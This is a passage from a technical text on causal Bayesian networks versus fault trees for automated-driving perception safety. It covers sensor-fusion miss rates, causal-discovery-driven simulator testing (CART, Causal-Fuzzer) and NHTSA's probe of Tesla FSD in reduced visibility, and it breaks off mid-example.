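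- P(missed | do(dense)) = 0.95 × 0.01627 × 0.0248 + 0.0001 × 0.0403 ≈ 3.87 × 10⁻⁴
- P(missed | do(light)) = 0.95 × 0.01370 × 0.00296 + 0.0001 × 0.0166 ≈ 0.40 × 10⁻⁴

The last factor in each line is the probability that exactly one sensor misses the object. Traffic density has no causes in the graph, so these rates need no adjustment.

The RCE of dense traffic is 3.874 / 0.402 ≈ 9.64, and the ACE is about 3.5 extra missed objects per 10,000. Almost all of the ratio comes from sensor 2, whose miss rate rises more than eightfold, while sensor 1's rises by less than a fifth.

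### Which condition matters most?

Fault-tree analysts rank basic events with importance measures. Gansch and colleagues use two of them:

- **Birnbaum importance** is the rate at which the probability of the top event changes with the probability of a basic event. For independent basic events, it equals P(top | event) − P(top | no event).
- **Risk reduction worth** is P(top) / P(top | no event), the factor by which the risk would fall if the event never occurred.

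For small objects, the fault tree gives a Birnbaum importance of (1 − 0.1) × 0.05 × 0.0084 = 3.78 × 10⁻⁴. Without small objects, only large occlusion would make sensor 1 vulnerable, so the risk would fall by a factor of 0.28 / 0.10 = 2.8. The published values for all four conditions follow, with Birnbaum importance in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Condition | Birnbaum, tree | Birnbaum, network | Risk reduction worth, tree | Risk reduction worth, network |
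|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Large occlusion | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | ∞ | 3.59 |
| Far object | 3.92 | 3.52 | ∞ | 2.31 |

The infinite values follow from the AND gate that joins traffic and distance. In the tree, sensor 2 never misses an object unless traffic is dense and the object is far away, so removing either condition removes all risk. This is unrealistic, and the network instead includes a small miss rate in every situation.

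The Birnbaum importance of occlusion, the highest in the network, is misleading. In a fault tree, basic events have no causes, so observing one is equivalent to setting it. In the network, occlusion has two causes, traffic density and object size, which also affect the sensors in other ways. The resulting confounding appears in the miss rates calculated from the published tables.

| Occlusion | Missed per 10,000 when observed | Missed per 10,000 when set |
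|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Partial | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| Large | 5.81 | 3.73 |

Among largely occluded objects, 62 per cent are in dense traffic, compared with 40 per cent of all objects, so sensor 2 does badly on them for reasons unrelated to occlusion. Unoccluded objects are also larger than average and more often in light traffic. The RCE of large occlusion is only 3.95, although the observed miss rate is almost 8 times as high with large occlusion as with none.

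The network's Birnbaum importance for occlusion, 4.39, is a difference between observed miss rates. If the analyst intervenes to set occlusion instead of observing it, the miss rate is 3.73 per 10,000 for large occlusion and about 1.55 for lesser occlusion, a difference of about 2.2. The other three conditions have no causes in the graph, so their importance values stay the same, and occlusion drops from first to last among the four.

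Gansch and colleagues propose an interventional risk reduction worth to avoid this error:

P(missed) / P(missed | do(reference value)).

The overall miss rate is 1.863 per 10,000. With no occlusion as the reference, the ordinary measure is 1.863 / 0.749 ≈ 2.49 and the interventional measure is 1.863 / 0.944 ≈ 1.97. Mounting sensor 1 higher might let it see over other vehicles. An engineer considering this change would expect up to 60 per cent fewer misses using the ordinary measure, but up to 49 per cent fewer using the interventional one. The 49 per cent is the explained share *σ* from the friction framework, which equals 1 minus the reciprocal of the interventional measure.

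The interventional measure also depends on the reference size. For small objects, it is 1.50 relative to "not small" but 1.14 relative to "normal". Setting every object to normal size also shrinks the large ones, which are easier to detect, and this cancels much of the gain from enlarging the small ones.

### Two conditions at once

Redundant sensors should protect against any single condition, so combinations of conditions are of particular interest. Gansch and colleagues set two conditions together and divide the resulting miss rate by the miss rate with both at their reference values. The highest ratio they report for any pair is 32.1, for dense traffic with large occlusion compared with light traffic and no occlusion.

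The fusion step explains this figure. Dense traffic multiplies the miss rate by 8.13 when there is no occlusion, and large occlusion multiplies it by 3.95 in light traffic. The two factors multiply (8.13 × 3.95 ≈ 32.1) because occlusion affects only sensor 1, traffic now acts only through sensor 2, and an object is almost always safe unless both sensors miss it. Together, the two conditions raise the miss rate from 0.24 to 7.57 per 10,000. Dense traffic alone would add 1.68 and occlusion alone 0.70, so about two thirds of the increase occurs only when the conditions coincide.

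However, a high ratio can also result from a low reference rate, so the following table adds the absolute rates, again calculated from the published tables.

| Pair of conditions | Ratio | Missed per 10,000 with both at reference | Missed per 10,000 with both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic, large occlusion | 32.1 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| Dense traffic, small object | 26.4 | 0.34 | 8.9 |
| Dense traffic, far object | 23.0 | 0.43 | 10.0 |
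| Large occlusion, far object | 20.3 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Small object, far object | 14.3 | 0.70 | 10.0 |
| Small object, large occlusion | 9.7 | 0.59 | 5.8 |

Gansch and colleagues recommend making the perception algorithms more robust against the first two pairs. The third pair deserves at least as much attention based on its absolute miss rate. The fusion step contributes little to this pair's effect, since both conditions act mainly on sensor 2, which misses 0.32 per cent of close objects in light traffic but 6.4 per cent of far objects in dense traffic.

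The third pair is also common. Dense traffic and a far object coincide for 12 per cent of objects, and these account for 0.12 × 9.97 ≈ 1.20 of the 1.86 misses per 10,000, or 64 per cent of the total. Dense traffic with large occlusion accounts for 28 per cent. (The groups overlap, because a far object can also be occluded.)

Gansch and colleagues also conclude that the fusion step is the most critical component and that improving its algorithm would reduce misses substantially. In their model, almost 99 per cent of missed objects are ones that neither sensor detected. A better fusion algorithm would therefore have to recover these objects, perhaps by retaining them from earlier images or by combining the raw sensor data before detection.

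### Following one path at a time

Dense traffic affects the fused list along two paths, one through occlusion and sensor 1 and the other directly through sensor 2. To decide which sensor to improve, the engineer needs to know how much of the effect each path carries. The engineer can measure this as a path-specific effect, by setting traffic density to "dense" along one path while keeping it at the reference value "light" along the other.

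No real street has dense and light traffic at once, so this quantity is counterfactual. In a simulator, the engineer could approximate it by replaying a scene in dense traffic and deleting the other vehicles from the input of sensor 2 only. In the network, the engineer calculates it by combining the miss rates above.

| Traffic on the occlusion path | Traffic on the path through sensor 2 | Missed per 10,000 |
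|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | 0.40 |
| Dense | Light | 0.48 |
| Light | Dense | 3.27 |
| Dense | Dense | 3.87 |

The occlusion path alone adds 0.08 misses per 10,000, about 2 per cent of the total effect of 3.47. The direct path alone adds 2.86, or 82 per cent. Gansch and colleagues report both percentages and conclude that almost the entire effect runs through sensor 2, although the two percentages do not add up to 100.

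The missing 0.53 misses per 10,000, about 15 per cent, arise only when both sensors get worse together. If their miss rates are *a* and *b* and dense traffic raises them by Δ*a* and Δ*b*, the probability that both miss an object becomes

(*a* + Δ*a*)(*b* + Δ*b*) = *ab* + *b*Δ*a* + *a*Δ*b* + Δ*a*Δ*b*.

The second term belongs to the occlusion path and the third to the direct path. The last term is an interaction and belongs to neither. Here it equals 0.00257 × 0.02184, and multiplying that product by the 95 per cent from the fusion step gives 0.53 × 10⁻⁴.

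The interaction matters when the engineer chooses a remedy. If a new mounting position stopped traffic from hiding objects from sensor 1, the miss rate in dense traffic would fall from 3.87 to 3.27 per 10,000, removing 18 per cent of the effect of traffic. Making sensor 2 insensitive to traffic would instead reduce the rate to 0.48 and remove 98 per cent of the effect. Either remedy alone eliminates the interaction, so the two reductions add up to more than the whole effect. The published figure of 2 per cent correctly describes the effect of occlusion when sensor 2 works as it does in light traffic, but it understates the benefit of preventing occlusion in dense traffic.

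Only some graphs allow this calculation. For graphs without hidden common causes, Gansch and colleagues cite the condition that no path under study may begin with the same arrow as a path outside the study. The example meets this condition because traffic density has separate arrows to occlusion and to sensor 2. If occlusion affected both sensors, two paths would begin with the arrow from traffic density to occlusion, and ordinary recordings would generally not be enough to separate them. Giving each sensor its own occlusion variable would help only if the two variables had no hidden common cause, such as the same parked van.

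### Six probabilities or forty-two

The fault tree needs six probabilities and the network needs 42, of which 18 describe occlusion alone. Engineers can check six numbers one by one, and with little data, they may be able to justify only a rough estimate of each. In their slides presenting the work, Gansch and colleagues list as challenges the large amount of data needed for rare events, drawing the graph, and verifying the network.

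Engineers have also used fault trees for decades. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that NASA largely abandoned numerical risk analysis after an early calculation gave the Apollo missions an unacceptably low chance of success, then returned to it after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Ruijters and Stoelinga add that manufacturers can use fault trees to document risks under European machinery law, and that the American aviation authority lists them among its tools for hazard analysis.

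The method has also been applied to automated driving. ISO 21448 recommends a version called cause tree analysis, and Koopmann and colleagues cite work that extends fault trees to triggering conditions for vehicles at SAE level 3 and above.

In the two-sensor example, the fault tree does fairly well. It gives 1.18 missed objects per 10,000, compared with 1.86 for the causal network, but the tree's independence assumption causes little of this gap. Averaged over all traffic, the sensors in the network miss 1.50 and 1.22 per cent of objects, and treating these misses as independent would still give 1.76 per 10,000. Most of the gap arises because the network's tables contain higher miss rates than the tree, especially for sensor 2. The tree also identifies dense traffic with a distant object, the combination behind 64 per cent of the misses in the network. The network is clearly better for judging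 occlusion, where observed rates overstate how much a remedy would help.

Both methods can underestimate the risk by omitting a cause that the sensors share. The network calculation multiplies the sensors' miss rates at each traffic density, which is correct only if the graph contains every shared cause. The graph omits fog, and if fog impairs both sensors, the true rate of double misses could be several times higher, as in the invented example above. An engineer can look for such a cause by comparing objects of the same size, distance and occlusion in equal traffic, and checking whether both sensors miss the same ones more often than multiplication predicts. In the model, both sensors miss only about 1.9 objects per 10,000, so collecting 100 double misses would require recordings of roughly half a million objects.

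Gansch and colleagues describe their example as close to a potential real application, but all its probabilities are invented. They call for validation with data from an actual system, with simulation as an intermediate step. Nobody appears to have published such a validation for a road vehicle by October 2026. Adee had earlier applied a Bayesian network to a real lidar-based vehicle detection system to find and model triggering conditions.

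The closest later work, *The Role of Real-World Data in Evaluating Causal Bayesian Networks* (2026), proposes guidelines for collecting data from physical robots to test networks learned in simulation, because causal relations learned in simulation can fail in the real world. More data will not remove every obstacle, however. *Causality-enhanced system reliability and safety analysis*, a review by Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes both fault trees and causal Bayesian networks as hard to adapt and hard to scale to large systems.

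## Finding missing causes in data: lidar recordings and simulated test drives

The two-sensor network would underestimate the risk if it omitted a shared cause such as fog. Recorded data can help reveal such missing causes. Researchers at Bosch had experts draw a graph for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and then searched recordings for scenes that the graph might not explain. A group in Naples used an algorithm to learn a graph from simulated test drives, then used that graph to choose further tests.

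### The experts' network

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, studied a test car with four lidar sensors on the corners of its roof and a neural network that detects other cars. A false negative in this study is a car in the labelled reference data without a detection at a matching position. The expert graph has seven variables:

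- weather → road condition → reflection → missed car
- weather → illumination → reflection
- occlusion → missed car
- truncation → missed car

Reflection means reflective effects from the road surface, and truncation means that part of the car lies outside the sensor's field of view. Two lidar experts and two safety researchers helped collect this knowledge, according to Adee's (2023) doctoral thesis on the same case, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*.

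Adee and colleagues estimated the probabilities from recordings made mostly on European motorways, using a random 80 per cent of the data for training. For each combination of occlusion, truncation and reflection, the learned miss rate is the number of missed cars divided by the total number of cars. They give the size of the dataset as about 20,000 labelled objects, but their counts for motorway and urban driving add up to about 200,500, of which only 863 are urban.

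### Looking for unusual scenes

The remaining 20 per cent of the data served to test the network. The test works as follows:

1. For each car, look up the probability that the network gives to the actual outcome (detected or missed) under the recorded conditions.
2. Calculate the share of training cars whose outcome was equally improbable or more so. This is the car's p-value. Many cars share the same probability, so the p-value is a range.
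3. Give the car a weight of 1 if the whole range is below 5 per cent, 0 if the whole range is above it, and a fraction if the range includes 5 per cent.
4. Flag the scene if the weights of its cars add up to more than 5 per cent of the number of cars.

An invented training set of 10,000 cars shows how this plays out when occlusion is the only cause of misses.

| Outcome | Cars | Probability in the network | Range of p-values | Weight |
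|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible car missed | 90 | 1% | 0 to 0.9% | 1 |
| Largely hidden car missed | 300 | 30% | 0.9 to 3.9% | 1 |
| Largely hidden car detected | 700 | 70% | 3.9 to 10.9% | 0.157 |
| Visible car detected | 8,910 | 99% | 10.9 to 100% | 0 |

A scene with 12 cars needs a total weight above 0.6 to be flagged, so one missed car is enough. A missed car has the same weight whether it was visible or largely hidden, even though the detector misses largely hidden cars 30 per cent of the time. The test even flags a 12-car scene without any misses if four of the cars were largely hidden, because 4 × 0.157 ≈ 0.63. Experts have to look at each flagged scene because the test finds rare outcomes, and the network may already account for some of them.

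### Traffic density as a new condition

On average, the test flagged 3.7 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect. Adee and colleagues had experts review the random split with the most flagged scenes. Among 62 scenes with unusual detection results, the experts suspected a new triggering condition in 33 and could not identify one in the other 29.

They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) 11 times and cars loaded on a trailer 5 times. They also noted 8 labelling errors, which are not triggering conditions. In those cases, the reference data may have been wrong and the detector right.

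The recordings already contained labels for some suspected causes. The researchers added these variables to the network one at a time, relearned the tables and counted the flagged scenes. They also tried removing truncation.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density → missed car | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density → occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
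| Traffic density → reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban road → missed car | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity → missed car | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation removed | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Traffic density became a confounder once its arrows to occlusion and misses were accepted, so any estimate of the effect of occlusion with the new network has to adjust for it. The experts left the type of road undecided because the data contain so little urban driving. No test of vehicle dimensions is reported, although the experts had named them as often as traffic density.

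### Why a better score does not prove an arrow

The number of flagged scenes is only an indirect measure of fit. In the invented example, the weights add up to 90 + 300 + 0.157 × 700 ≈ 500, or 5 per cent of the cars, and the total would be about the same with any other network. A new arrow therefore cannot reduce the total weight in the training data. It only shifts weight from some cars to others, and the count of flagged scenes falls when the weight is concentrated in fewer scenes. This can happen because the network has improved, but a more direct check is to compare the probability that each network assigns to the test data as a whole.

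Even a real improvement in fit shows only an association. The experts also suspected that a divider on the road could be a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all cars are on roads with a divider that hides part of the oncoming traffic. The detector misses 6 per cent of cars there and 2 per cent elsewhere, however dense the traffic. Traffic is dense for 80 per cent of cars on divided roads and 20 per cent of cars on other roads. The miss rate is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 per cent in dense traffic and 2.8 per cent otherwise. Adding an arrow from traffic density to missed cars would improve the fit, but changing the density would leave the overall miss rate at 4 per cent. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third, missing variable might explain their result for traffic density.

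Distance is a likely candidate for a missing common cause. In the thesis, Adee divides the test car's surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 metres and finds that detection is better close to the car. A distant car is also more likely to be occluded by another vehicle. The search for new conditions pools all distances, so part of the apparent effect of occlusion may be due to distance.

The fit also does not determine which way an arrow points, as with luminance and detection. A network with the arrow between traffic density and occlusion reversed would fit the recordings equally well. The experts can still rule out the reversed arrow because they know from experience, not from the recordings, that hiding a car from a sensor does not bring more traffic onto the road.

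### How an algorithm finds arrows

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from statistical dependencies. If rain causes reflections only by wetting the road, then rain and reflections are associated overall but independent among equally wet roads. Three graphs produce this pattern:

- rain → wet road → reflection
- rain ← wet road → reflection
- rain ← wet road ← reflection

Independence tests on three variables cannot distinguish a chain from a fork, however much data is available. They can distinguish a collider from both, because its two causes are independent overall and become associated only when its value is held fixed. Graphs with the same independencies form a Markov equivalence class, and many algorithms can identify only the class.

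*Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) sorts the algorithms into three families. Constraint-based algorithms such as PC test for independence, as above. Score-based algorithms such as GES search for the graph with the best fit, usually with a penalty for extra arrows. Algorithms such as LiNGAM assume a particular form of equation. If speed affects braking through a linear equation with non-Gaussian noise, the errors in predicting braking from speed are independent of speed, but the errors in predicting speed from braking depend on braking. LiNGAM uses this difference to infer that the arrow runs from speed to braking.

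Most algorithms rely on some or all of the following assumptions:

- Markov condition: once its direct causes are known, each variable is independent of everything that it does not affect.
- Faithfulness: every independence in the data follows from d-separation in the graph, and none is a numerical coincidence.
- Causal sufficiency: the data include every common cause of two recorded variables.

The divider example violates causal sufficiency if nobody recorded the dividers. FCI and related algorithms do not need this assumption, but they leave more arrows undecided.

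### When two paths cancel

Faithfulness fails if a condition acts along two paths with opposite effects of equal size. Suppose that it rains in half of all encounters. Rain makes late detection and hard braking more likely, but it also makes the planner drive slowly more often. The true graph is

- rain → hard braking
- rain → speed → hard braking

and the (invented) probabilities are as follows.

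| Weather | Share of encounters at low speed | Hard braking at low speed | Hard braking at high speed | Hard braking overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 25% | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Rain | 75% | 6% | 14% | 8% |

Rain adds 4 percentage points at either speed, but the change in speed removes them again: 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8 and 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 14 = 8. A constraint-based algorithm therefore finds no association between rain and hard braking and draws no arrow between them. Both are associated with speed, and at a fixed speed they are associated with each other. This is the trace of a collider, so the algorithm returns

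- rain → speed ← hard braking

Hard braking occurs in (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 per cent of encounters under do(low speed) and (10 + 14) / 2 = 12 per cent under do(high speed). An engineer who used the graph with the wrong arrow would expect no benefit from a rule to drive slowly. The wrong arrow looks plausible because braking does reduce speed.

Exact cancellation can be a design goal in an automated vehicle, as with the planner that slowed down on slippery roads, though in many fields it would be a strange coincidence. Approximate cancellation causes the same problem in small samples. With 50 rainy and 50 dry test drives and braking rates around 8 per cent, the difference in rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the algorithm could easily miss a total effect of that size.

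### CART: choosing tests with a learned graph

Giamattei and colleagues built a program, CART (causal-reasoning-driven testing), that looks for failures of Pylot, a research driving system, in the CARLA simulator. A test has 16 inputs, including the road type, the weather, the target speed and the presence of other road users. The six safety requirements are that Pylot should follow the centre of its lane, avoid vehicles, pedestrians and static objects, obey traffic rules and arrive in time.

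CART repeats these steps:

1. It learns a graph from all tests so far with GFCI, an algorithm that combines independence tests with a score, and fits an equation to each variable that has causes.
2. It selects the six tests that came closest to violating the requirements.
3. For each of these, it picks one input to change. Half of the time, this is the input with the most arrows to the requirements, and otherwise it is a random one.
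4. For each possible value of the input, it estimates the mean outcomes under do(input = value) from 1,000 random draws.
5. It runs the most dangerous of these hypothetical tests in CARLA and adds the result to the data.

Simulating a drive takes about nine minutes, but generating a test takes about seven seconds, so CART can discard many unpromising tests without losing much time.

The comparison included random testing and three search programs. MOSA and FITEST develop new tests from the most critical earlier ones. SAMOTA does the same but uses ordinary statistical models to predict outcomes, which makes it the most similar to CART. Each program ran for 20 two-hour sessions, with time for roughly 11 tests in each. CART and one version of SAMOTA started with data from 39 or 100 earlier tests.

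| Program | Earlier tests | Mean violations per session | Involving other vehicles | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 100 | 13.65 | 6.10 | 7.50 |
| CART | 39 | 10.95 | 5.25 | 5.65 |
| SAMOTA | 100 | 8.80 | 3.20 | 5.45 |
| SAMOTA | 39 | 9.45 | 3.50 | 5.90 |
| SAMOTA | 0 | 9.10 | 2.45 | 6.55 |
| Random | 0 | 5.25 | 2.65 | 3.20 |
| FITEST | 0 | 4.90 | 1.70 | 3.05 |
| MOSA | 0 | 4.50 | 2.10 | 2.15 |

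When both had 100 earlier tests, CART found about 55 per cent more violations than SAMOTA, a statistically significant difference. With 39 earlier tests, CART's lead over SAMOTA could be due to chance. More than half of CART's violations were late arrivals, which are less serious than collisions, and its tests resembled each other more than SAMOTA's did. No program found a violation involving a pedestrian.

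In separate sessions, the goal was to violate as many of the six requirements as possible. CART with 100 earlier tests typically violated three, and the other programs typically violated two.

The two-hour budget excludes the earlier tests, and running 100 of them takes about 15 hours. CART is therefore worth using mainly when a project already has such data or plans to test for much longer than two hours.

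### Did the arrows make the difference?

Giamattei and colleagues attribute CART's success to causal reasoning, which removes the influence of confounders. But the inputs of the 100 earlier tests were drawn independently at random, like the settings at the simulated junction, so they had no confounders to remove. The advantage may have come from other differences between the programs, such as the type of equation CART fits or the fact that it tries every value of an input. None of the baselines combines CART's search with a non-causal prediction model, so the comparison cannot show whether causal reasoning was responsible.

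One published excerpt from a learned graph shows road type as a confounder, with an arrow from it to target speed. Both are inputs, so road type cannot influence target speed in the simulator unless the test generator links them. The arrow could be a chance result, or it could reflect how CART chose its tests rather than how Pylot drives. If CART finds collisions at 40 km/h on crossroads and then runs many similar tests, crossroads and 40 km/h become associated in its database.

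CART learned the same graph from 100 tests as from 150, and Giamattei and colleagues conclude that 100 were enough to come close to the true graph. The agreement suggests that random error is small, but it is little evidence against systematic error. An algorithm whose assumptions fail can also return the same wrong graph each time, as in the rain example, where the arrow would still be reversed after a million encounters.

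### Causal-Fuzzer

Fuzzing tests a system by repeatedly changing its inputs, partly at random, to provoke failures. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use it to test Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the LGSVL simulator. Their program, Causal-Fuzzer, changes the routes and speeds of the vehicles around the one Apollo drives.

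It divides the area within 50 metres of Apollo's vehicle into 32 fields and describes each moment of a test drive with 39 yes-or-no variables. Thirty-two record whether another vehicle occupies each field, five record what Apollo is doing (accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right or driving steadily), and two record whether Apollo or another vehicle caused a collision. After each drive, LiNGAM learns a graph from these moments.

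Causal-Fuzzer then uses the graph to judge how varied its tests are, and keeps those whose arrows differ from those of earlier tests. It also uses the graph to estimate how strongly each surrounding vehicle influences Apollo, and changes the most influential vehicles more often. In one example, a vehicle in the next lane has an estimated influence of 0.73 and an oncoming vehicle 0.04.

The comparison covered four driving tasks on straight roads and at junctions without traffic lights. Each program had two ten-hour runs per task. The table gives averages over all tasks.

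| Program | Violations | Distinct combinations of arrows in violations | Scenarios before the first critical one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 | 32 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 | 72 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 | 93 |
| Random | 7.5 | 5.6 | 79 |

Causal-Fuzzer achieved about 90 per cent more variety than AV-Fuzzer. Tang and colleagues report 134 per cent more variety than the best baseline, but that figure is relative to DoppelTest, which achieved less variety than AV-Fuzzer. The measure also favours Causal-Fuzzer, whose search directly rewards new combinations of arrows. The number of violations is a fairer comparison, and Causal-Fuzzer found the most in all four tasks. In the lane-change task, however, it needed 69 scenarios to find the first critical one, compared with 27 for AV-Fuzzer. Two runs per task are too few to show how much these results vary by chance.

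The graphs were learned with LiNGAM, which assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus continuous noise that is independent of them. The data violate this assumption. For example, if a vehicle ahead (0 or 1) influences braking (0 or 1) with a weight of 0.6, the noise must be 0 or 1 without a vehicle ahead and −0.6 or 0.4 with one. The noise is therefore neither continuous nor independent of the cause, so the proof that LiNGAM finds the right causal directions does not apply.

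Changes over time are also difficult to represent. A vehicle ahead makes Apollo brake, and braking then changes which field that vehicle occupies a moment later. A graph without time steps or loops can include only one of these influences. Tang and colleagues checked the graphs statistically, but with data from the same scenarios.

Tang and colleagues also call each vehicle's score an average causal effect, a term that usually means the average difference in outcomes between two interventions. Causal-Fuzzer instead sums the weights of all arrows leaving the fields the vehicle occupied and averages that sum over the drive. Positive and negative weights can cancel, so a vehicle that makes Apollo brake more and accelerate less might receive a score near zero.

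*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe traffic scene and identifies the road user whose behaviour matters most for a potential conflict. It then changes that road user's behaviour as little as possible, removing its safety margins in space and time, and a generative model of traffic simulates how the others react. The aim is to produce dangerous but realistic scenes. Like Causal-Fuzzer, the method concerns the behaviour of other road users, not conditions such as rain or glare.

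### Finding failures and measuring effects

A program that searches for failures can be useful even if its graph is wrong. CART and Causal-Fuzzer run every test they select, so each violation they report occurred in the simulator. A wrong arrow mostly wastes time, but it could also make the search neglect an important input, such as speed in the rain example. Both programs choose at random about half of the time, which limits this risk.

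There is good evidence that the learned graphs help the search. The average number of violations fell from 98.4 to 52.6 when Tang and colleagues chose vehicles at random instead of using the graph, and to 71.8 when they only stopped rewarding new arrows. They did not compare the graph with a simple rule such as changing the nearest vehicle most often, which might work nearly as well.

None of this shows that the estimated effects are correct. Giamattei and colleagues trained CART's model on 50 random tests and used it to predict how critical 50 others would be. Its error was 5 to 6 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for SAMOTA's models, although SAMOTA was slightly better at ranking the tests. They also tried five discovery algorithms, which can produce different graphs, and found no significant difference in accuracy. If several graphs predict equally well, good predictions are only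 weak evidence that the arrows in any one of them are correct.

A list of failures can also mislead. To illustrate how multiple violations help with debugging, Giamattei and colleagues show ten tests in which Pylot violated the requirement to avoid other vehicles. Nine of the tests included at least one two-wheeler, so they suggest that Pylot may detect two-wheelers poorly. But a two-wheeler could appear in front, in the adjacent lane or in the opposite lane. If each of these three positions had one in half of all tests, independently of the others, 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent of tests would include at least one two-wheeler anyway. A two-wheeler directly in front is a better candidate for the cause, since one was there in eight of the ten tests, when five would be expected under the same assumption.

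A randomised experiment can settle the question in the simulator. The engineer runs 200 tests with a two-wheeler in front and 200 without, and draws all other inputs at random. If the collision rates are 20 and 10 per cent, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the effect is clear. At nine minutes per test, the experiment takes 60 hours on one machine. The search program is a good way to choose which of the 16 inputs deserves such an effort. (Whether the effect carries over to real roads is a separate question, as the rain in CARLA showed.)

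### Expert graphs and learned graphs

Adee and colleagues chose an expert graph for their lidar study partly because the number of possible graphs grows quickly with the number of variables. Seven variables allow more than a billion graphs without cycles, and recordings of rare failures contain too little information to choose between them reliably. Experts can often tell the direction of an arrow without data. They can also suggest variables that nobody has recorded, such as cars on a trailer, whereas an algorithm can only connect the variables in its dataset.

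Experts can miss even obvious causes when they draw a causal graph. In the same study, they left traffic density out of their first network, although dense traffic hides cars from a sensor. They are likely to do worse on how perception, prediction and planning interact inside a driving system, since these interactions may surprise even its developers. An algorithm can relearn the graph after every software update, and it isn't biased toward a favourite explanation.

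The choice between an expert-drawn causal graph and one learned from data depends on whether someone can check the arrows by experiment. Nobody can repeat a recorded road drive with different traffic, and a wrong arrow leads to a wrong adjustment set and a wrong effect estimate. An expert graph that others can dispute, with data used to search for gaps, is therefore safer for road recordings. In a simulator, an engineer can test any suspicious arrow from an input to an outcome by changing the input, so a learned graph does less harm.

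The two approaches also combine well. *CRRL (2026)*, a reinforcement learning method that helps autonomous systems recover from failures, learns its graph with the CausalNex library but uses knowledge about driving to restrict the possible arrows. Giamattei and colleagues mention that CART could accept such restrictions too, but they left them out to keep the process fully automatic and avoid giving CART an unfair advantage. For simulated tests, two rules would need hardly any expertise: no arrow may enter an input that the tester sets, and no outcome may cause an input. The first rule alone would have excluded the arrow from road type to target speed.

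## Fog, darkness and glare in road and crash records

Analysts cannot assign fog to half of the traffic on a public road, so they have to use observational records. Crash reports omit trips without a crash, and recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, so estimating how much fog, darkness or glare increases crash risk requires both.

### Nine crashes in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating since October 2024 how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software performs in such conditions. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system that a human has to supervise. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

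| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A fatal crash occurs with FSD in use |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of the crash |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, based on four crashes and covering about 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, with nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles |
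| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September |

The outcome under investigation has changed along the way. In NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the problem was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase, it was a failure to detect the degraded state and to warn the driver. A missing warning and a crash are different variables, because glare can lead to a crash along two paths:

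- glare → poor image → missed vehicle → crash
- glare → poor image → warning → driver takes over → crash

The effect of glare on crashes therefore depends on the warning as well as the cameras. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of one such warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons in its letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. If drivers now respond more slowly, glare causes more crashes than before, even with identical cameras.

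In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the vehicles had received it. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents, according to the opening summary of the investigation's second phase, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

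The latest official document is NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), which sets the September deadline. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an article about a crash on 13 October 2026, still described the case as an engineering analysis.

The purpose of a defect investigation is to find weaknesses in the design, and nine crashes can be enough for that. But NHTSA selected these nine because visibility was poor, so they cannot be used to estimate how much glare or fog raises the crash rate. All nine would have occurred in poor visibility even if it had no effect on FSD.

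### When the definition includes the failure

In its letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, and that impair the system's ability to properly classify objects or the road ahead. Darkness may not qualify if the headlights compensate for it, and rain may not qualify if the wipers remove it. Fog does not qualify if FSD still recognises everything correctly.

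This is a sensible way to find failures, but it makes the condition depend on the software. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million km in fog, and the software has trouble classifying objects on 1 million of them, where 50 crashes occur. An update then halves that distance to 500,000 km, and crashes there fall to 25.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million km of fog | 5 | 2.5 |
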